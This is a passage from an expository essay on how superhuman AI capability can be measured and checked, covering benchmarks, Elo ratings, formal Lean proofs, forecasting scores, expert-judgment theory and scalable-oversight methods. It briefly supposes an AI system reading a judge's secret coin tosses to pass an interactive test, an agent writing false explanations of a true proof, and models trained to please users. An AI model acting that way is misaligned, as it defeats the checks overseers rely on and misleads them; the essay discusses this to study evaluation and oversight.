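Some comparisons don't need a common scale, though. A system that beats the best humans at every task in a set is ahead however one weights those tasks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to this, because it requires a large lead in virtually all domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from brains. This forecast doesn't follow from their point about scales, because a system can be ahead in many dimensions at once.

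Like IQ, even a strong common factor has no fixed unit. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, notes that somebody who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than somebody who gets 4. "Twice as intelligent as a person" is therefore unclear, even when said of a system that beats everyone at a given list of tasks.

### Tests that run out of hard questions

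A test can't measure ability beyond its hardest question. If the best specialists score 98% and two AI systems both score 100%, one may be slightly better than the specialists and the other vastly better. Writing harder questions gets more difficult as AI improves, because the people who write them usually need to know the answers.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) avoids this by starting with the answer. A computer picks a rule, uses it to produce a sequence, and asks the system being tested to continue the sequence. The correct continuation is therefore known, even if no person or machine could work out the rule from the sequence. The sequence must also be long enough to exclude rival rules. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c, if the nth letter appears n times, or d, if every letter after a appears twice.

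Difficulty depends on the probability a language model assigns to the rule's description, given the sequence, and on the number of steps needed to apply the rule. A less probable description makes a question harder. Hernández-Orallo measures difficulty in bits, and each extra bit doubles the expected work of searching for the rule. A fairly small model can check the questions. Twelve AI models took the first version of the test, and their scores fell as the estimated difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79).

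The language model is the reference machine here, so "simple" means roughly what is simple to express in human language. That is more sensible than using an arbitrary computer, though it is still a choice. The method also works only for problems that someone can build backwards from a solution. It could show that a system finds patterns no person can find, but not that it would make a better doctor or minister.

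### Answer keys that contain mistakes

Many tests have the opposite problem, because the questions are real but people had to supply the answers. Suppose specialists label 1,000 scans as "cancer" or "no cancer" and get 90% of them right. If a system is right with probability a, the key is right with probability k, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a × k + (1 − a) × (1 − k)

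The second term covers the scans that both get wrong, where they agree because there are only two possible answers. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the agreement rate is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 89.2%.

| System | Actually right | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the specialists, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Right 99% of the time, independent errors | 99% | 89.2% |
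| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 90% | 82% |

The lowest scores in the table belong to systems with independent errors, and the highest belongs to a system no better than the specialists. The key also makes an excellent system almost impossible to tell from a perfect one, because their expected scores differ by 0.8 points, while chance typically moves a score on 1,000 scans by about one point.

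The disagreements are more informative than the score. The system that is right 99% of the time would disagree with the key on about 108 of the 1,000 scans, and it would be right about 99 of those. A judge who obtained biopsies for those patients would discover that the system was better than the specialists, but asking the same specialists to look again might only repeat their mistakes.

### Manheim's argument

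In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the researcher David Manheim generalises from problems like these. Developers usually measure AI against human judgments, which works well while the best people are better than the AI. Once the AI is nearly as good as they are, its better answers start to look like errors. In 1970 grandmasters could have graded a chess program's moves quite reliably, but by the late 1990s the moves they preferred weren't always the ones that won. Manheim expects AI to become far better than the best humans in many fields without anyone being able to tell.

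He exempts fields that have another standard. In competitive games, programs can play one another. In mathematics, people can check a proof they couldn't have found. Some real-world outcomes, such as car accidents, are easy to count. Even there, the measurement may show that a system is better than people without showing how much better. Driverless cars have to obey the speed limit, so their accident record doesn't show whether they would still be safer than human drivers at much higher speeds.

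Medicine is his main example of a field where the problem remains. Suppose an AI system finds cancer on a scan that looks clear to every radiologist. The test counts this as a false alarm. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, that would show the system was right, but only if somebody goes back and checks. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If the system recommends a drug that doctors believe is dangerous for the patient, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

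These examples support a somewhat weaker conclusion than Manheim's. Superhuman ability can be measured in such cases, but only if somebody is willing to pay, wait and sometimes let the system act against expert advice. A hospital could follow up every patient whose scan caused a disagreement, but this would take money and a year. A randomised trial could compare the system's treatments with the doctors', although an ethics committee would be reluctant to approve treatments that doctors consider harmful.

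## Testing where the result can be checked

In competitive games and mathematics, the fields that Manheim exempts, the judge can be much less able than the system. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who has won, and a small program can check a proof that no person could have found. These fields have ground truth, a correct answer that depends on neither the system nor its judge, so testers don't have to rely on an answer key that may contain experts' mistakes.

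### Playing against people

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess players use. It predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%. A could reach that by winning 82 games out of 100 and drawing the other 18. The expected score is 76% with a 200-point lead and 99% with an 800-point lead.

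After each game, a player's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score)

where K is usually 10 for top players. When A beats B, A gains only 0.9 points, because the formula already predicted a win. When A loses, A drops 9.1. Over many games the ratings settle at values that predict the results well.

Since the formula uses only differences, adding 500 points to everyone in a chess club would change none of its predictions. Ratings from two groups that never play each other therefore can't be compared. Suppose an engine is rated 3,600 on a list where engines play only engines, and the best human is rated 2,840 on the international federation's list. We can't use the difference of 760 to predict that the engine would score 99% against the human, because whoever started the engine list could have chosen a starting number that made the difference 260 or 1,260. Only games between people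 and engines can connect the two lists.

Several well-known matches did this:

| Year | Engine and opponent | Score | Lead implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov | 3½–2½ | 58 points |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 | 0 |
| 2005 | Hydra, Michael Adams | 5½–½ | 417 points |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik | 4–2 | 120 points |

Kasparov and Kramnik were world champions at the time, and Adams was in the top ten. Such short matches are weak evidence on their own, because if no game ended in a draw, an equally strong player would score at least 4 out of 6 about a third of the time. Manheim thinks engines didn't pull far ahead of the best people until around a decade after Deep Blue's victory. He adds that a grandmaster who lost to an engine couldn't necessarily have told whether it was slightly or vastly better.

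Scores against earlier engines showed how far later engines had moved ahead of humans. If a new engine scores 91% against one rated 120 points above the world champion, the rating formula puts the new engine 520 points above the champion. Handicap games test the lead more directly. In 2016 the engine Komodo won 2½–1½ against the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after giving him a head start, such as an extra pawn, in each of the four games.

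A perfect score shows only the minimum size of an engine's lead. If an engine wins 100 games out of 100, its true expected score is at least 97%, at the 95% confidence level. That corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, but the real lead could be far larger.

Adding up leads also assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weaker ones, which isn't always true. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at Go, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that was much better than any professional in normal play. Another program had found a weakness in how it handled encircled groups of stones, and Pelrine learned to exploit this. A rating summarises results against the usual opponents, so it can justify the claim that a program beats the best humans when they play normally, but not that it beats everyone who has studied its weaknesses.

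### Answers that anyone can confirm

Most problems have no opponent, but a judge can still check answers to some of them with a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to confirm. A finished sudoku is its own certificate, and cryptography provides a more important example.

In 2000 the American standards institute NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that now help to secure much of the web. The designers set each curve's parameters by putting a "seed", a string of 160 bits, through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can practically reverse. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found curves with a secret weakness.

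In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 for the origin of five seeds, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. The best lead was a second-hand report that Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who produced the seeds, had said he hashed a joke along the lines of "Jerry deserves a raise" and then forgot the exact words. Valsorda appealed to password crackers because they are good at guessing phrases.

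The phrase never turned up. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the real origin of the seeds in less than half an hour. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that Claude guessed the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s and wrote a program to look for traces of 34 possible variants. In several seeds, the top bit or bits of every 32-bit block were zero, which is typical of a generator called lrand48. Claude then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting point, which was the time on the computer's clock.

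People can check the answer without following this reasoning. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* explains that Anthropic published its code along with every starting time and position. For the widely used curve P-256, a checker starts the generator with a particular moment on 16 August 1997, produces 1,842 candidates and finds that the last one matches all 160 bits of the official seed.

A coincidence is practically impossible. A searcher choosing from 34 generators, about 4 billion starting times and 2,000 positions could produce roughly 2⁴⁸ different strings. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so the chance that any of those strings would match an unrelated seed is about 2⁻¹¹², or one in 5 × 10³³. Valsorda reproduced the result, and the prize money went to charity. The finding makes a backdoor much less plausible, though we still don't know where one other seed and several related numbers came from.

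The certificate proves that the answer is right but is little evidence of how hard it was to find. Human searchers had three years and a cash incentive, but they were looking for a sentence that probably never existed. Nobody knows how quickly a good cryptographer would have found the answer if they had started with random number generators. Claude was better than those searchers at deciding where to look, but that doesn't show that it is superhuman at cryptography.

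Some discoveries in the same field are harder to verify. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. If an attack is practical to run, anyone can confirm that it works by testing a forged signature with the scheme's own checking procedure. Experts have to check the argument instead if the attack reduces the computation needed for forgery but still leaves it impractical.

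Certificates are most useful when finding an answer is much harder than checking it. Sudoku on grids of any size belongs to NP, the class of problems for which the time needed to check an answer grows only moderately with the size of the problem. P is the class for which the time needed to find an answer also grows only moderately. Most researchers believe that some NP problems are not in P, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open, so the general gap between solving and checking is an assumption.

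Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. The hypothesis implied that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, takes a time that grows exponentially with n. Disproving it doesn't settle P versus NP, because the time needed could still grow at a rate between exponential and moderate. 2^√n grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, but with 10,000 variables it is still about 10³⁰ steps. Even if P and NP were the same, a checked certificate would be just as convincing, though judges would in principle have less need for a stronger mind to find the answers.

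### Persuading a judge with secret coin tosses

It is usually easier to certify that something exists than that it doesn't. For example, two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) are the same if moving the points, without cutting or adding lines, can turn one into the other. A list of which point matches which certifies that they are the same. If they are different, no such list exists, and large graphs have too many possible matchings to try them all.

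In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a powerful solver to convince a judge that two graphs are different, even if the judge can't work this out alone. In a small example, the first graph could be a hexagon and the second two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point touches two lines.

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
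2. The judge redraws that graph with its points in a random order and shows the drawing to the solver.
3. The solver says which graph it came from.
4. The judge and the solver repeat this with a new toss and a new drawing.

If the graphs are different, a sufficiently able solver gets every answer right. If they are the same, a random redrawing is equally likely to have come from either one, so it contains no information about the coin, and even an infinitely intelligent solver would be right only half the time. The chance of getting twenty in a row right by luck is (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

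A blind tasting works the same way. Someone who can't tell two wines apart can still find out whether a friend can, by pouring them in a random order and keeping the order secret.

The judge's random numbers must stay secret. An AI system that could read them, perhaps because it ran on the same computer as the judge, would pass the test every time. The test also convinces only the judge who runs it, because a third party shown a record of twenty correct answers can't rule out that the judge gave the solver the random numbers.

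In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the idea by proving that a judge with a modest computer can use random questions to check any answer that takes a moderate amount of memory to find, even if finding it takes an astronomical time. A 2020 theorem, MIP* = RE, shows that a judge could quickly confirm that a program eventually stops, however long it runs, by questioning two all-powerful solvers that share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. These results apply only to questions that somebody can state mathematically, so they don't provide a way to check whether a treaty is fair.

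### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof also lets a weak judge check a strong solver, but the check needs no secrets and anyone can repeat it. Mathematicians usually write such proofs in a programming language called Lean. The theorem, every definition it uses and every step of the proof are code. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the proof passes, its statement is established and nobody needs to read the proof, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains.

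People checked one another's work this way before AI could write such proofs. In 2020 Fields Medal winner Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check one of his proofs because hardly anyone else knew the subject well enough to judge it. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that after half a year they confirmed it was correct.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when subtracting natural numbers. Someone who forgot this could prove that n − 5 is never negative and wrongly conclude that n is always at least 5.

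A more serious mismatch occurred in November 2025, when the company Harmonic announced that its AI system had solved a problem posed decades earlier by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system took six hours, and a proof checker accepted the result. But Erdős had described the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. The system had correctly proved the version without that condition, which is easier because it follows from a known theorem, as the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025).

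Someone writing a proof dishonestly or carelessly can also add an axiom that assumes the result. Lean users therefore recommend writing the target theorem in a separate file beforehand, so that a program can compare it with what the proof establishes. A person still has to check that the target says what was intended. When AI agents formalised a central part of the proof of MIP* = RE, one of the people who proved the original theorem helped to check the formal statement and every definition beneath it for weakened conclusions and hidden assumptions (*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE*, 2026).

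### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he developed with Claude over about six weeks. The next day two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

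The statement was unusually easy to judge. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit their argument. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires one. A specialist can check the few lines of the formal version, and the definition of the zeta function, against any textbook.

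The verifiers then looked for other ways the proof could be wrong. They confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. To guard against a fault in one checker, they used several, written independently in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers also ran the checks on an exported copy that couldn't execute malicious code from the original files.

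Checking the proof took far less time than finding it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran one checker in 3 minutes 15 seconds and another in just under 28 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Finding the proof took six weeks, more than 2,000 times as long as the slower run.

This is strong evidence of superhuman ability, because every mathematician who had tried since 1859 had fallen short of this result. But a mathematician and an AI system set the record together. Alpöge chose the general direction, although he has said that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Claude would have to prove something comparable without such guidance to show that it alone is better than the best humans at this kind of problem.

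### Yang–Mills theory and the meaning of a theorem

Some theorems are much harder to state. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and a proof that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of existence on 26 October 2026. According to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), its models had written an ordinary proof by 9 September, and the company waited for the Lean version, which took until 16 October.

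Five physicists from outside the company, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, spent about two weeks assessing it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean code, which has around a million lines, corresponded to the problem. They said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The kernel had already checked the logic, so the physicists had to judge what the code meant. That requires far more expertise here than it does for the Riemann hypothesis, because a formal statement that a quantum field theory exists must first define one.

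The mathematician Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem isn't the one the prize asks for. The official problem description excludes existence proofs that rely on compactness alone. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations must contain a sequence that approaches some limit, but it may reveal little about that limit. For example, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains an endless sequence that approaches some value, but knowing this doesn't tell you the value. To qualify, a compactness proof must also establish important properties of the limit, and Woit thinks OpenAI's doesn't.

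One of the five physicists, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote that description, so the committee can hardly have misread it through ignorance. The two sides disagree about what the theorem is worth, and neither side's case depends on an error in the proof. A proof checker can't settle that disagreement. It also can't confirm that a company has described its theorem accurately, because it checks only the theorem stated in the code. OpenAI's announcement also covered broader theories, including a "unified completion" of the standard model of particle physics. Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that this theory has no Higgs field and therefore can't be the standard model.

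### Old theorems, and proofs that don't match

AI companies have also formalised mathematics that people had already proved. An internal Anthropic model wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days with only occasional guidance, although the company had expected the work to take years. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how the company's agents found their own tasks and worked on them in parallel.

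These projects show superhuman speed at translating known mathematics into code, but not an ability to discover new mathematics. Fermat's theorem is easy to state, so the risk of proving the wrong thing is small. But a reference work contains thousands of definitions, and an error in one could change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

A formal proof may not confirm the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors and produced a valid proof of the theorem, but the written proof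 was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest version in Lean requires five, because the two use different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that it is wrong. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

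### Forecasts and experiments

Outside mathematics, the world itself can supply the answer if the judge waits. A forecaster writes down a probability before an event, and the judge scores it afterwards. The Brier score is the usual method:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

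Under this rule, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 100% raises the expected score to 0.30, and a forecast of 50% raises it to 0.25.

One good forecast is weak evidence of skill, because anyone who makes enough confident forecasts will get some right. Suppose an AI system's true average score is 0.18 and the best human forecasters' is 0.20, where lower is better, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. A judge would need about 440 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the system's advantage, and more if many of the questions depended on the same election or war.

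Judges can avoid the wait by asking a model about events that happened after its training data ended. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way, using 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The newest model, GPT-5.4, chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. In one case it predicted that a finding about opioid drugs would come in November 2029, but researchers had published it by December 2025.

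These results compare the models with guessing rather than with scientists, and stronger models have appeared since. But they show that explaining how something might be done and predicting whether it will be done are separate abilities, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

CASP, a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, shortens the wait in another way. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have worked out but not yet published, so no entrant could have seen the answers. Entrants predict each structure from the protein's chemical sequence, and the organisers compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy on most of the proteins.

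Medicine often has no hidden answers to test a system against. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients die within five years under treatment plans written by doctors, and 8% would die under plans written by an AI system. A randomised trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the results wouldn't be available until five years after the last patient joined. By then, the company that made the system would probably have replaced it several times, so the trial would have compared doctors with an obsolete version.

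Doctors can use a faster measure, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of the final outcome, but it can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. A randomised trial then found that some of the drugs increased deaths. An AI system that excelled at improving the faster measure could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

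### Knowing that a result is right

Proofs have traditionally given mathematicians the highest degree of certainty and understanding, according to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The proofs of 2026 have provided certainty without much understanding. The committee on Yang–Mills theory wrote of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet follow every argument in his own proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard was delighted by the result but thought it "slightly unsatisfying" for an AI system to have found the proof.

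If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked, a mathematician can use the result to bound how unevenly the primes are spread, even without understanding the proof. But judging whether the same method would work on a different function requires understanding why it worked on the zeta function.

Researchers are trying to extract that understanding from the code. Within hours of the Yang–Mills formalisation's release, several groups had AI agents writing explanations of it. The kernel doesn't check those explanations, which are ordinary prose. An agent could give a false argument for a true theorem, as in the faulty proof about x³ − x² − x + 1, and the mistake would be much harder to spot in a thousand-page document.

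## Judging answers that nobody can check directly

No proof checker can assess a company's strategy, a long-range medical recommendation or a judgement about which line of research is worth ten years' work. Whoever judges such an answer usually has to decide before the outcome is known, as with the government's thirty-year energy plan. People face a similar problem whenever they rely on someone who knows more than they do. Philosophers have asked how a novice can judge an expert, and AI researchers have added tests of their own.

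### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Plato had raised a similar question, whether a layman can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. For Goldman, an expert knows many more truths about a subject than most people and can use them to answer new questions. Novices can't test for this by comparing the expert's opinions with their own, because they have none worth relying on. They can still use five kinds of evidence:

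1. the arguments the experts give
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
4. signs of interest or bias
5. track records

Researchers disagree about whether any of this applies to machines. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the comparison requires only that an AI system can be a source people have reason to trust, not that it is an expert. Koskinen is more doubtful in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, because accounts of how scientists trust one another don't fit a system whose workings no person can follow. The five kinds of evidence don't all apply equally well to machines, so it helps to consider them separately.

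Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth replies may show only debating skill. His warning matters more with language models, because they write fluently whether or not they are right. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worry that plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that readers feel they know something without having judged it. They also argue that language models don't track truth at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026, but their worry about fluency doesn't depend on it.

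Agreement is worth much less from machines than from people. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an adviser endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The adviser's endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability to 80%. If a second adviser agrees, the odds are multiplied again by

P(second agrees, given that the first does and the claim is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first does and the claim is false)

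| Second adviser | Second factor | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable and independent | 4 | 94% |
| Agrees with the first 95% of the time if the claim is true, 80% if it is false | 1.19 | 83% |
| Always repeats the first | 1 | 80% |

Goldman's example of the last case is a guru with slavish followers, who add nothing to what the guru said even if there are a thousand of them. Copies of one AI model are close to this case, and models from different companies may be nearly as close, since they learn from much of the same text.

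Credentials have a related weakness when they are used to judge machines. A medical exam is good evidence about human candidates partly because those who pass usually have other abilities that it doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is frightened, but a machine can pass without having those abilities. Outside evaluators are more useful, but once a system is more capable than they are, they face the same problem as the novice.

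Bias is often easier to detect. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Anyone can look up who owns an AI model, but it is harder to find out what its training rewarded. Two rival companies may both have rewarded answers that users like.

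Track records are the most reliable way to judge expertise when answers can't be checked directly. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only people with astronomical knowledge can judge it today, but anyone will be able to on the day. A novice can therefore check past predictions and infer that someone who is repeatedly right has special knowledge. An AI system can answer thousands of such questions, far more than any human expert would. However, a track record applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and companies replace their models within months. Goldman allows novices to extend their trust in proven experts to the people those experts train. Extending trust from one model to the next would be riskier, because a new training method may have changed what the model learned.

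*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, objects that using such criteria in any depth takes expertise too. For instance, a forecaster's record is impressive only if the questions were hard, and a novice may not know whether they were. The technical methods that follow are meant to reduce how much the judge has to know.

### Looking for contradictions

A judge who can't check either of two answers can sometimes tell that they contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general method, in which a tester asks a system several questions whose true answers must be consistent and looks for answers that aren't. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. At least one of these must be wrong, because a team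 has to survive the group stage to win.

They tried the method on chess programs, which are already superhuman. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. When they rotated and reflected 200,000 such positions, the evaluations of the program Leela Chess Zero changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them. The scale runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In one position from a real game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After Black played the move Leela recommended, the estimate fell to zero, so even a beginner could tell that one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

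Such failures are rare, so a judge may have to hunt for them. Fluri and colleagues used a program that evolved positions to maximize the contradictions, and it found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Leela still beats every human player, so a contradiction refutes a particular answer but not the claim that the system is better than people overall.

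Language models did much worse. GPT-4 estimated the chance that something would happen and, separately, the chance that it wouldn't. In 10.9% of cases, the two estimates added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how badly a forecaster's predictions contradict each other by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Suppose a forecaster gives two rival candidates a 60% chance each of winning the same election. A trader could sell the forecaster a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if its candidate wins. Since only one candidate can win, the trader collects $1.20, pays out at most $1, and makes at least 20 cents.

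This score is available immediately, while the forecasts may take years to resolve. It can also indicate accuracy. Models that contradicted themselves less about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a recession if oil prices double, tended to forecast better, with correlations of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Other checks were much less informative. On one set of questions, models that contradicted themselves more about whether something would or wouldn't happen were, if anything, slightly better forecasters. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028, so people can compare models now.

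By late 2026 the best models pass most simple checks, so researchers use harder ones. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven models obey the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X, given z), summed over every possibility z

Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance that a news source is careful. It also assigns a report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. It should then put the chance that the report is true at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. If its direct estimate is 60%, its estimates are inconsistent, with a gap of 18 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of less than two percentage points, but the weaker models had much larger ones. Potash's questions had known answers, so the gaps could be compared with the models' errors. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations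 of 0.40 to 0.62).

Part of that link is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same thing are far apart, at least one is far from the truth. The gap doesn't show which. The inaccurate estimate was more often the direct answer for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the calculated one for Claude Haiku 5.5. A judge can use the gap to decide which answers to check more closely, but not to correct them.

Passing the consistency checks proves much less than failing them. A forecaster who knows nothing can answer 50% to every question and never contradict themselves about whether an event will or won't happen. A model could also give perfectly consistent advice based on one false assumption about how economies work.

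Removing contradictions doesn't reliably bring a system closer to the truth either. When Paleka and colleagues automatically adjusted a model's forecasts to fit together, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model that became more consistent on most checks after training on forecasting, but less so on negation. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues report that a language model with no special training removed every measured contradiction from a set of forecasts but made them about 4% less accurate.

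Yuan and colleagues did better with a model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling the forecasts. It cut contradictions by 82–90% and forecasting error by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy came from evidence in the reasoning rather than from making the forecasts consistent.

### Experts who can only rule things out

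Some problems cross so many fields that no single expert can solve them, but a specialist may still recognise a wrong answer. For example, a patient's symptoms might have four possible explanations, one each in cardiology, oncology, neurology and immunology. The cardiologist can't name the disease but is sure it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

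Suppose each case has K options and an expert marks one of the wrong ones at random. A system with accuracy A is wrong in a share 1 − A of the cases, and when it is wrong it has one chance in K − 1 of having picked the marked option. It therefore picks the marked option in a share (1 − A)/(K − 1) of all cases. Turned round, this gives

estimated accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of cases where the system picks the marked option

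With four options and a share of 5%, the estimate is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%, and calculating it doesn't require knowing any of the correct diagnoses.

The formula works only if the marked option is chosen at random from the wrong options. Yin and colleagues arrange this by choosing a specialist at random for each case and asking only whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. If specialists could choose which cases to comment on, they would probably rule out the obvious mistakes. A system might then be wrong 15% of the time, always because it picks a tempting option that no specialist feels able to exclude. It would never pick a marked option, so its estimated accuracy would be 100%.

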